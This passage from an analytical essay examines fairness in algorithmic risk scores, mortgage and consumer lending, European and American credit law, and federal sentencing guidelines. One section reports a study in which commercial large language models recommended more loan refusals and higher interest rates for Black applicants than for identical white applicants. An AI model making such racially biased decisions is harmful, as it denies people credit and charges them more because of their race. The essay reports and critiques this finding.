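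A lender can also discriminate by leaving facts out. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its risk estimates on applicants' neighbourhoods and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If majority and minority applicants in each neighbourhood default equally often, the estimates are calibrated. The bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky neighbourhoods.

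The added fact may itself be a protected characteristic. Women are typically less likely to commit future violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin has used separate tools for men and women for this reason. A man and a woman with identical records then get different scores. This breaches formal equality if "the same rule" means treating identical records alike, but not if it means treating equal risks alike.

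Developers can also build the comparison between groups into training. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, did this with records of about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used the risk tool RisCanvi since 2009. They fitted a simple points system, then searched almost equally accurate systems for those with the smallest gaps in error rates by age, sex and nationality. When they tested these systems on people released in 2019, the largest gap between any two groups was about five percentage points.

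A system chosen in this way applies one set of weights and one cutoff to every prisoner, so it keeps formal equality when it makes decisions. Hayek would probably still have objected, since the developers picked the weights knowing which groups those weights would help. Training also does not remove the mathematical conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable flags. Suppose a score flags 20% of non-reoffenders and misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups of the worked example. Of the people it flags, 75% in group A will reoffend but only 43% in group B, so members of group B can complain that a flag overstates their risk.

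### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Separate cutoffs seem to sacrifice individuals for the sake of groups, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* concludes that group fairness may unavoidably damage individual fairness. Binns thinks the conflict lies elsewhere.

In one of Binns's examples, a bank's records show that women repaid less reliably than men. The bank discovers that its clerks gave men more leeway over deadlines, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. It decides that neither factor should count against future applicants. The bank could then use a group measure and equalise approval rates, or use individual fairness and adjust the women's repayment records before measuring how similar the women are to the men. Dwork and colleagues had already mentioned a similar adjustment, in which colleges add points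 to disadvantaged students' test scores.

Now suppose the bank finds that the difference between men's and women's records comes entirely from their own choices. It could apply individual fairness to the raw records or use calibration, a group measure. Either way, a man and a woman with the same record would probably get the same decision. So the choice between individual and group measures matters less than the bank's view of why men and women differ. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a worse raw record has to dispute that view, and can't simply appeal to individual fairness.

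Binns is right that the formulas don't create the disagreement. But an adjustment based on group averages can be accurate for women as a group and still be wrong for a particular woman or man. A woman whose clerk gave her plenty of leeway would benefit from it, while a single father with unpredictable expenses would not. He could accept everything the bank says about men and women in general and still have a good complaint. Binns makes a similar point, that neither family of measures delivers individual justice.

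### Equally accurate models that disagree

For any set of records, developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but give some people different results. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and distinguishes choices that developers make for a reason from those they make by convention and those that are arbitrary, such as the choice of random seed, a number that determines the random steps in training. Changing the seed can turn a refusal into an approval, even though the seed has nothing to do with the applicant.

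Singh and Castillo measured how often this kind of disagreement arises in Catalonia. They found 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two models picked at random gave the same result for a prisoner 91% of the time, but for about 30% of prisoners at least one model's result differed from the others. Most of these prisoners were close to the cutoff.

Researchers dispute whether "arbitrary" is the right word for such results. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) follow Creel and Hellman in calling a model arbitrary only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes. By this definition, equally accurate models aren't arbitrary, because they all serve those purposes. They accept that relying on a single model may be unfair for other reasons. They also point out that scarcity makes many allocations equally good. An employer with 10 jobs and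 25 qualified applicants can choose from over 3.2 million different groups of 10 qualified people.

That is a sensible use of the word, but it won't satisfy a prisoner rated high risk by the prison's chosen model and low risk by 77 others. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with models they had built without trying to narrow the gaps between groups, this policy reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. RisCanvi, by comparison, missed 84% of reoffenders. The policy suits decisions about punishment better than lending from a fixed budget.

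Another option is to leave the doubtful cases to people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, recommends referring patients to experts when the models disagree. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a survey of 357 people, who generally preferred human deciders and disliked both picking one model and choosing between models at random. But Houston's magistrates disagreed with each other too. Sending a close case to a magistrate replaces the arbitrary choice of a model with the arbitrary choice of a magistrate, unless the magistrate can find out something that wasn't in the models' data.

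Human reviewers may also keep arbitrary differences between models from affecting decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but which score the officers saw made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and references, and the university used no cutoff. If an agency refuses everyone below a cutoff, the choice of model decides the outcome for applicants whom the models place on opposite sides of it.

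Fairness figures can depend on chance. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research in which gaps between groups varied substantially from one training run to the next, and in which different design and evaluation choices gave the same model very different fairness scores. A developer could therefore train a model 50 times and show the regulator only the run with the smallest gap, so an auditor would need to see all 50 runs.

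### Facts that nobody recorded

Equally accurate models can also agree on a decision and all be wrong. Jain and colleagues warn that flaws in the available data may lead every good model to treat some qualified people as risky. The recovered patient could easily be one of them if the form asks only about the current job. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls a decision epistemically correct if it follows from the evidence and the level of risk the decider has accepted, and normatively correct if it is right given the truth about the person. Refusing the patient may be epistemically correct but normatively wrong.

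Individual fairness can't detect this kind of mistake if d uses only what is in the files, because the distance between two people with identical files is then zero. Someone still has to discover what the files leave out. In Houston, Manchanda and colleagues had to read the court forms to find the details that distinguished two men charged with family assault. If the men's database entries had matched in every other respect, individual fairness would have required the magistrate to treat them alike. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) acknowledges that the right measure of similarity often won't be a simple function of the features a model receives.

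Group measures miss such facts because they are calculated only from counts of people. In group B of the worked example, the score wrongly flags eight of the 80 people who won't reoffend. Suppose one of the eight has a job waiting and a brother who will house him, but the data has no field for either fact. A caseworker learns this and removes his flag, but mistakenly flags someone else among the 80. The PPV and both error rates stay the same. If the caseworker had made no new mistake, the false positive rate would have fallen from 10% to 8.75%, a change that an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

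## Automated lending decisions

American mortgage lenders decide millions of applications. Since 2018, all but the smaller lenders have had to report both what their software recommended and what they decided, so researchers can check which applicants benefit when staff depart from the software's recommendations.

### How a lender reaches a decision

Someone who wants an American mortgage first contacts a lender or broker, and a loan officer or online form checks their credit score and stated income. People with a low score or income may give up at this point. The others send in a formal application with payslips, tax returns and bank statements. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes how the lender then runs the details through an automated underwriting system, which estimates the risk of default with a statistical model and checks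 that the loan meets the conditions of a government-backed programme. The system recommends approval only if the risk is below a cutoff and the loan is eligible.

The most widely used system, Desktop Underwriter, belongs to Fannie Mae, a mortgage company under government control. It considers factors including late payments, existing debts, the size of the deposit, savings and the share of income that would go on debt payments. It may not use race, or neighbourhood as a proxy for race. Fannie Mae doesn't list length of employment among the system's factors, though individual lenders may consider it.

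An underwriter in a separate department makes the final decision and may refuse an applicant the software passed, perhaps because the lender can't verify the applicant's income. The underwriter may also approve an applicant the software failed, for example if the applicant has a good explanation for a problem in their credit history. The recovered patient would want an underwriter with that power.

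Many lenders also set requirements, called overlays, that are stricter than those of the government programmes. If an overlay is a fixed minimum credit score, the underwriter must apply it, but the lender's managers chose to adopt it.

The lender also has to set a price. In the simplest case, a borrower takes out a one-year loan and either repays it in full or repays nothing. If p is the probability of default and t is the average return the lender wants, the interest rate has to be

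rate = (1 + t) ÷ (1 − p) − 1.

A lender aiming for an 8% return would charge 13.7% to a borrower with a 5% risk of default and 20% to one with a 10% risk. Some online lenders leave the approval and the price entirely to software. At other lenders, staff may have discretion over the price, exceptions, and how much help they give with the paperwork.

### When staff overrule the software

Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. The gap would still have been about nine percentage points if lenders had followed the software, so staff discretion did not create most of it. The software would have refused Black applicants more often because, on average, they had lower credit scores and larger debts.

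But staff and software often refused different people. The table shows how many percentage points higher lenders' refusal rate was for minority applicants than for white applicants as Bhutta and colleagues compared increasingly similar people.

| Applicants compared | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 | 3.1 |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Also similar in credit score, debts, deposit, income and lender | 2 | 1 |

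The last figure was 1.4 for Asian applicants. In the early 1990s, the economist Alicia Munnell and colleagues found a gap of about eight points for Black and Hispanic applicants, so lenders' treatment of similar applicants seems to have become much more equal since then.

The remaining gap appeared when staff overrode the software. They were more likely to refuse a minority applicant whom it had passed, and more likely to approve a white applicant whom it had failed. Bhutta and colleagues think that risks missing from their data explain at least part of this apparent favouritism. The lenders that were strictest with white applicants also had the largest racial gaps, while the most lenient had almost none. Stricter lenders also had fewer late payments, which suggests that their extra requirements measured risk.

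This explanation fits Black applicants better than Hispanic or Asian applicants. The software, which has no information about race, recommended against Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than against white applicants who looked the same in the researchers' data, so it must have found some additional risk in their files. This difference was very small for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Lenders often attributed these groups' extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify.

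Those reasons may be true and still reflect unequal treatment, if staff ask one applicant for a missing payslip but let another's application lapse. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service, and cite research showing that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application with a minority loan officer. An audit that starts from the finished file would not detect these differences in service.

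The gap also remained when applications moved online. If anything, it was larger at fintech lenders, the online firms that automate most of the process.

Lenders have their own reasons to limit their staff's discretion. Khoei, summarising recent research on consumer credit, cites a study by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams in which automated underwriting raised profits, partly by reducing conflicts of interest between lenders and their staff. For example, a loan officer who earns a commission on each loan has a reason to approve weak applications.

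### Who pays more

Approved borrowers can still face discrimination in the interest rate. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) looked for it in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, using mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and a similar company, Freddie Mac. The two companies bear the risk of default on these mortgages and charge lenders for it according to the band that the borrower's credit score and deposit fall into. The lender therefore has no credit-risk reason to charge one borrower more than another in the same band.

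Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid higher rates, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. In an earlier draft, Bartlett and colleagues put the difference at 0.079 percentage points for house purchases and 0.036 for refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $237 a year for a purchase and $108 for a refinancing. Fintech lenders had gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, but smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Software can produce such a gap without a loan officer, for instance by charging more where few lenders compete.

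Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, dispute how to interpret gaps like these. American borrowers can pay "discount points", an upfront fee, in exchange for a lower interest rate. Bhutta and Hizmo found that differences in points offset the gaps in rates. Lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same combinations of rates and points, but the two groups chose differently, possibly because minority borrowers had less cash to spare.

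This answers the charge that lenders quoted different prices to borrowers of different races. But the defence rests on formal equality, and a borrower with no savings can't really choose the low rate. In the 2018–19 data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained rate gaps of only 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or one to two dollars a month on a $200,000 loan.

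### Loans without credit risk

In March 2020 the US government created the Paycheck Protection Program to keep small businesses going through the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed their size as a percentage of payroll. Lenders had no default risk to consider, but they received far more applications than they could process and had to decide which to handle first.

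In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) inferred the race of business owners from names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans. Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses. Factors other than discrimination explained much of this difference. Automated lenders can afford to make small loans and don't need a branch nearby, and Black-owned firms tended to be small and in areas with few branches. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to borrow from a fintech lender, but only 12 points more likely after the researchers adjusted for size, location and other characteristics.

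Some small banks automated partway through the programme by handing their processing to a software company. Compared with similar banks that didn't automate, the share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by six percentage points, from 4.4%. With the same kind of adjustment, the rise was 4.3 percentage points.

Lendio, an online marketplace, routed about 280,000 completed loan applications to banks and fintech lenders almost at random, and applicants could not choose where theirs went. Fintech lenders were equally likely to lend to Black-owned and other firms, while conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms whose applications went to a conventional lender were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to get no loan from any lender.

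The benefit of automation was greatest in areas with more racial hostility, which Howell and colleagues measured partly by racist Google searches. Together with the absence of credit risk, this makes prejudice a plausible explanation for some of the gap. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence of the same pattern in mortgages, perhaps because regulators watch mortgage lending closely.

As with the identity cards in La Paz, most applicants were entitled to what they asked for. The software verified payrolls and did not have to predict who would repay, so these results provide little evidence about ordinary loans, where software must make that prediction.

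### Scores for people with little history

Better predictions could help lenders refuse fewer reliable borrowers. In 2022 Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than white borrowers to gain if mortgage lenders replaced older statistical models with machine learning. Bhutta and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that better models could slightly narrow the gap in refusals. Both can be true, because a model that approves more people in every group may also spread their interest rates further apart.

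Credit scores are based on people's credit files, some of which contain very little. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, show that the scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their files contain less information, not because the model is poorly chosen. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in mortgage approval by about half.

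An imprecise credit score harms reliable borrowers even when it isn't biased against their group. Suppose two groups each contain 50 safe applicants, with a 5% risk of default, and 50 risky ones, with a 35% risk, so the average risk in both groups is 20%. The score sorts applicants correctly 90% of the time in the first group, whose members have extensive credit records, but only 60% of the time in the second, whose members have sparse ones.

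In the first group, 50 people get a good score. Of these, 45 are safe and 5 are risky, so their average risk is 8%. In the second group, 50 people also get a good score, but only 30 are safe, and their average risk is 17%. A lender that accepts risks up to 10% will lend to 45 safe people in the first group and none in the second. It treats people with the same estimated risk equally, but a reliable person with little credit history cannot get a loan.

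More facts would help here, as they would for the recovered patient. Fannie Mae's system now counts rent payments and can assess the cash flow of applicants with no credit score.

### Language models as underwriters

A language model could read documents that are not used to calculate a score, such as a landlord's reference or the patient's letter. A lender might then be tempted to let the model make the decision too.

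Bowen, Price and colleagues took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and had several commercial large language models recommend a decision and an interest rate. According to the abstract that Public Citizen reproduces in *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were largest for riskier loans and applicants with low credit scores, and they appeared in several generations of models from three companies.

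Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This instruction is easy to add, and current models may behave differently. But a lender's treatment of Black applicants could then depend on one sentence that no applicant sees and an employee could delete by accident. A lender could reduce this risk by using the model only to extract facts, such as the dates of the patient's treatment, and then applying a published rule or a tested score to those facts.

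### The cost of ignoring race and sex

A model that ignored race and sex could still misjudge people. Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, studied 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform where software made every approval and pricing decision without using race or sex.

They compared how much profit the loans made. Suppose that, among people with identical files, 6% of women and 10% of men default, and that half are women. A model that can't use sex assigns them all a risk of 8%, and a lender aiming for an 8% return charges everyone 17.4%. The lender then earns about 10.3% on the women, who pay too much for their actual risk, and 5.7% on the men, who pay too little. Comparing profits can therefore reveal unequal treatment that comparing interest rates would not.

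On the real platform, loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built one from the same inputs. Their score overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors. It would also have raised the approval rate for women by about 1.5 points, lowered it for Black applicants by about three, and raised Black borrowers' interest rates by 0.8 points on average. Leaving race and sex out therefore hurt women and helped Black applicants, although the law protects both groups.

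Coots and colleagues had to infer race and sex from names and addresses. Their test covers only people who got loans, so it would not detect a lender that turned Black applicants away at random and charged the rest a fair price. Still, the findings are a problem for anyone who thinks fairness just means removing race and sex from the data. They are equally a problem for anyone who favours whatever predicts best, because American law forbids correcting for race and sex as disparate treatment.

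### A refusal in rural Finland

The Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi did use sex, and in the direction that would have favoured women on the American platform. In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, but the company refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, when he asked why, the company first replied that it owed him no reason. It then said that it had relied on a statistical score, and conceded that this could seem unfair to an individual.

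The man had no record of missed payments, so the scoring system gave him points based on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. The points depended on how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company never asked about his income. If he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, he would have got the credit.

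Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi in March 2018. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once. The tribunal ordered the company to stop or pay €100,000. Svea Ekonomi argued that no outside body should define its credit criteria. It said it would appeal but never did.

Under the ruling, the company was wrong both to use the traits it did and to refuse the man without assessing him individually. The first objection is easy to defend, since the company refused him partly because of his sex and language. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, quotes the Finnish ombudsman's remark that the case shows "anybody can be discriminated against". A young Finnish-speaking man isn't a typical victim of discrimination, so a theory that protects only disadvantaged groups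 can't easily explain why his treatment was wrong.

The objection to the lack of individual assessment applies more broadly. AlgorithmWatch interprets the ruling to mean that a lender can't refuse someone solely on a score that contains nothing about that person's own credit history. The tribunal also said that nobody can deduce ability to pay from where a person lives, even with statistics. That is factually doubtful, because default rates may well differ between places. The tribunal could more safely have said that the man should not have to answer for his neighbours' debts when the company could have asked about his income. This objection applies less to the 24-month rule, which uses each applicant's own record.

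### European rules on automated credit decisions

In 2019, Finland's data protection authority objected to the same company's automatic upper age limit, since age alone doesn't show whether someone can pay (*The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, European Data Protection Board website, 2019). It also classified the company's online credit service as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, and ordered the company to explain the logic of its decisions to applicants.

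Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect people. A lender may use such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case arose after a lender refused someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. Had the court agreed, a rejected applicant could have been left without an explanation, because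 the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked and the bureau could say it hadn't decided anything.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what applicants may find out about automated decisions. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but showing how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

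An explanation of this kind would help the returning mother more than the patient, who already knows why the application failed. If the lender tells her that she would have qualified if her leave had counted as employment, she knows what to challenge. Article 22 may entitle the patient to a human reviewer, but it doesn't require that reviewer to make an exception.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The companies that build and use these systems have further duties covering risk management, documentation, suitable data and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

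Under the Act's preamble, systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people don't count as AI. This has the odd result that a sophisticated learned score has to meet the high-risk requirements, while the cruder 24-month rule probably doesn't. Article 22 can apply to both.

### American credit law after the 2026 rule

American law has moved the other way. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. For decades Regulation B recognised an "effects test", a disparate-impact test like the one in *Griggs*. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have accepted no justification from lenders except judging creditworthiness. A lender can't defend higher prices for Black borrowers by saying that the market allowed it to charge more.

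In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the proposal and published the final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) notes that the bureau had never before taken the position that the Act excludes disparate-impact claims. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

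In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's interpretation of the Act. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, the second such case according to Law360. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

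*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that lenders still refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. Bhutta and colleagues' figures show a disparity in the same direction, but suggest that most of the overall gap comes from differences in recorded risk. The effects test was partly meant for such cases, because it depends on whether a lender needs the requirements that exclude people. Bhutta and colleagues suggest that lenders' extra requirements may not be entirely justified on loans where the government bears most of the risk.

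After the change, the returning mother can still allege disparate treatment if the lender singles out maternity leave. Otherwise, Regulation B no longer supports her claim, and she would have to persuade a court that the Act itself does. She would also need to show that the rule excludes more women than men, but lenders are not allowed to record applicants' sex for loans other than mortgages. A regulator can estimate sex from thousands of names, as Coots and colleagues did, but one refused applicant can't.

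The rule also restricts special programmes that lenders use to reach groups they once excluded. Waiving the 24-month requirement for women returning from leave might fall under that restriction. Counting parental leave as employment for both men and women would be a safer way to help these women.

### What the lender should do about the 24-month rule

Hayek and Scalia would probably tell the lender to publish the whole specification and allow no one to waive it. The mortgage data partly support this view, because white applicants rejected by the software were more likely than similar minority applicants to be approved anyway. But a firm rule can still include written exceptions for documented illness and parental leave.

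A follower of Aristotle would accept those exceptions but still want an underwriter to read applicants' explanations, because the list won't cover every good reason for a gap. American mortgage lenders already work this way. The patient should get the loan under either arrangement, so the disagreement is about applicants whose circumstances nobody foresaw.

Neither approach helps the man who drifts from job to job. If he has paid his rent on time for six years, a score that includes rent payments might approve him, and so might a caseworker who looked at his bank statements. Either would serve the weaker ideal of individual justice better than the current rule does. Eidelson would presumably accept both, since they rely on the man's own conduct. The man could no longer work out in advance when he will qualify, but he may never reach 24 months under the current rule.

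A lender that shared Lippert-Rasmussen's concern with harm might include sex in a score if that stopped it from overcharging women. American law and the Finnish ruling both bar this. The lender can still look for facts that explain why women default less than men with similar files, and use those instead.

As a compromise, a lender can let staff approve people whom the rule refuses, but never the reverse. This can widen the gap in refusal rates between groups, even though nobody loses a loan. Suppose, as before, that the rule refuses 130 of 500 women and 70 of 500 men, and that staff then approve 25 of those women and 35 of those men. The refusal rate falls from 26% to 21% for women and from 14% to 7% for men. Sixty more people get loans, but women are now three times as likely as men to be refused, when before they were not quite twice as likely. A lender that wants to keep this power should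 make staff record a reason for every exception, compare who gets them, and write the reasons that recur into the rule.

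## Sentencing guidelines and risk scores

A lender that keeps records can learn within a few years whether its staff's exceptions favour men. Sentencing in American federal courts allows a similar test of discretion over a much longer period. Judges chose sentences almost freely until 1987, had to follow detailed guidelines until 2005, and have treated those guidelines as advice since.

### The sentencing grid

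For most of the twentieth century Congress set only broad limits on punishment, such as zero to twenty years, and judges chose a sentence within them to fit the offender. According to *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi 2013), Congress cited studies in 1984 showing that sentences varied with the offender's race and sex, the judge and the district, and it created a Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines. The first guidelines appeared in 1987. Congress also required the recommended ranges to be narrow, with the top exceeding the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater (U.S. Sentencing Commission 2025).

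The U.S. federal sentencing guidelines use a grid of 258 boxes, with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's criminal record. Every type of crime has a base level, which is 4 for trespass and 32 for kidnapping, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *An Overview of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*. Details of the crime then raise or lower the level.

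Suppose a man commits a crime with a base level of 10 and abuses a position of trust to do it, which adds two levels. He has recently served one sentence of two years, worth three criminal history points, and another of 90 days, worth two. His five points put him in the third column of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), which gives a range of 15 to 21 months at level 12. If he pleads guilty and accepts responsibility, his level normally drops by two, and the range falls to 10 to 16 months. If he also had a clean record, it would be 6 to 12 months.

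A spreadsheet could do this calculation, which does not account for why the defendant needed the money or who will look after his children. Under the binding guidelines, a judge could impose a sentence outside the range, called a departure, only for specified reasons, and the Commission told judges that family ties and employment were not ordinarily relevant.

In *United States v. Booker* (2005) the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory because judges had been deciding facts that forced sentences upwards, such as the weight of drugs involved, and the Constitution reserves such facts for juries. The Court's reason did not concern unusual offenders, but the ruling gave judges back much of their old discretion. Judges must still calculate the guideline range, and in fiscal year 2024 they did so for 61,678 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing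 Process*. They then weigh a list of general factors set by Congress, including the offender's history and character, and may impose a sentence outside the range, which lawyers call a variance.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission removed departures from the guidelines on 1 November 2025 because judges had come to rely far more on variances (*2025 Amendments in Brief*, 2025). It kept a few in another form, such as the reduction for helping prosecutors. A year later it deleted 26 of the 298 details that can raise or lower an offence level, because courts seldom applied them (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026).

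This is a little discouraging for an agency that hopes to list every good exception in advance. The Commission spent decades listing circumstances that might justify a different sentence, but judges with a choice mostly preferred an open standard. The list may not have been bad, since a judge who can reach the same result under a general standard has little reason to search a manual for the right paragraph.

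### Did discretion bring disparities back?

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Booker*, predicted that the old disparities were certain to return. Differences between judges did, to some extent. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and found that disparities between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. So the binding guidelines had suppressed some of the variation between judges that their designers disliked.

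The evidence on race is much more contested. In 2010 the Commission reported that the gap in sentence length between Black and white men in otherwise similar cases had grown from 5.5% to 23.3% since *Booker* and the decisions that followed it. A 2013 update put the later figure at 19.5%.

Starr and Rehavi think the Commission was wrong to measure disparity by comparing sentences with the guidelines' recommendations. Suppose police arrest a Black man and a white man for the same drug deal. The prosecutor charges the Black man with an offence that carries at least ten years, and the white man with one for which the guidelines recommend six. The judge gives each man exactly the recommended sentence. The Commission's method would show no disparity, but comparing the sentences of people arrested for the same conduct would show a gap of at least four years. The Commission's method can also make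 it look like favouritism when a judge shortens a sentence to make up for an unfair charge.

Starr and Rehavi therefore followed cases from arrest onwards. Among men sentenced between 2007 and 2009, Black men got sentences about 10% longer than white men with similar arrests and records. The prosecutor's initial choice of charge explained between half and all of the gap. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to charge a Black man as a white man with an offence carrying a mandatory minimum, the lowest sentence Congress allows a judge to give. The gap did not widen just after *Booker*, and may have narrowed slightly.

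Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found instead that the gap between Black and white defendants' prison sentences grew by two months after *Booker*, about 4% of an average sentence. The gap grew more among judges appointed after the decision, who had never had to follow the grid.

That detail may explain some of the disagreement. Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden change in the months around *Booker*, because over longer periods the decision's effect is hard to separate from other changes. But hardly any of the new judges could have been sentencing by then. If judges trained on the binding grid kept their old habits, the effect of discretion would have emerged slowly, as they retired.

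Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, studied several legal changes that loosened or tightened the guidelines and found that racial gaps shrank or stayed about the same when judges had more freedom. The gap grew after the guidelines became advisory, but mainly because mandatory minimums, which fall more heavily on minority defendants, came to matter more. Yang found that prosecutors responded to *Booker* by charging more Black defendants with offences that carried binding minimums.

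The U.S. Sentencing Commission's latest report on the subject (2023) covers fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men, and Hispanic men received sentences 11.2% longer. Most of the difference came from decisions about whether to imprison someone at all. Black men were 23.4% less likely than white men to get probation. Among people who went to prison, Black men's terms were 4.7% longer than white men's, but among those sentenced to more than five years, Black men's terms were about 1% shorter.

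Racial differences are thus largest in less serious cases, where a judge can realistically choose between prison and probation. This pattern counts against judicial discretion. But the Commission compares people at sentencing, so it may miss differences that arose when prosecutors chose the charges, and those choices matter most in serious cases.

### How rules move power to prosecutors

American scholars call this the "hydraulic" theory of discretion. Stephanos Bibas compares criminal justice to a tube of toothpaste, because leniency squeezed out of the judge's end moves to the prosecutor's. Starr and Rehavi correct this account by noting that prosecutors always had almost unlimited discretion over charges. The guidelines gave them more power because the charge now came much closer to determining the sentence.

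Under the guidelines, a prosecutor could tell a defendant fairly precisely what sentence he would serve if he pleaded guilty and what he risked if he did not. Guilty pleas rose from 87% of federal convictions when the guidelines took effect to 97% by 2004. In a 1996 survey, about three quarters of district judges and chief probation officers said that prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence. Judges could reject the facts the two sides had agreed on, but only 8% said they looked beyond plea agreements even fairly often, and a quarter said they never did.

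Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, shows how this can work with a single number, the weight of the drugs in a case. Until 2010, a crack-cocaine dealer faced at least ten years in prison if the case involved 50 grams or more. Congress then raised the threshold to 280 grams. Prosecutors can count more than the drugs police found on the dealer, including amounts that informants describe or everything that a group of dealers sold together.

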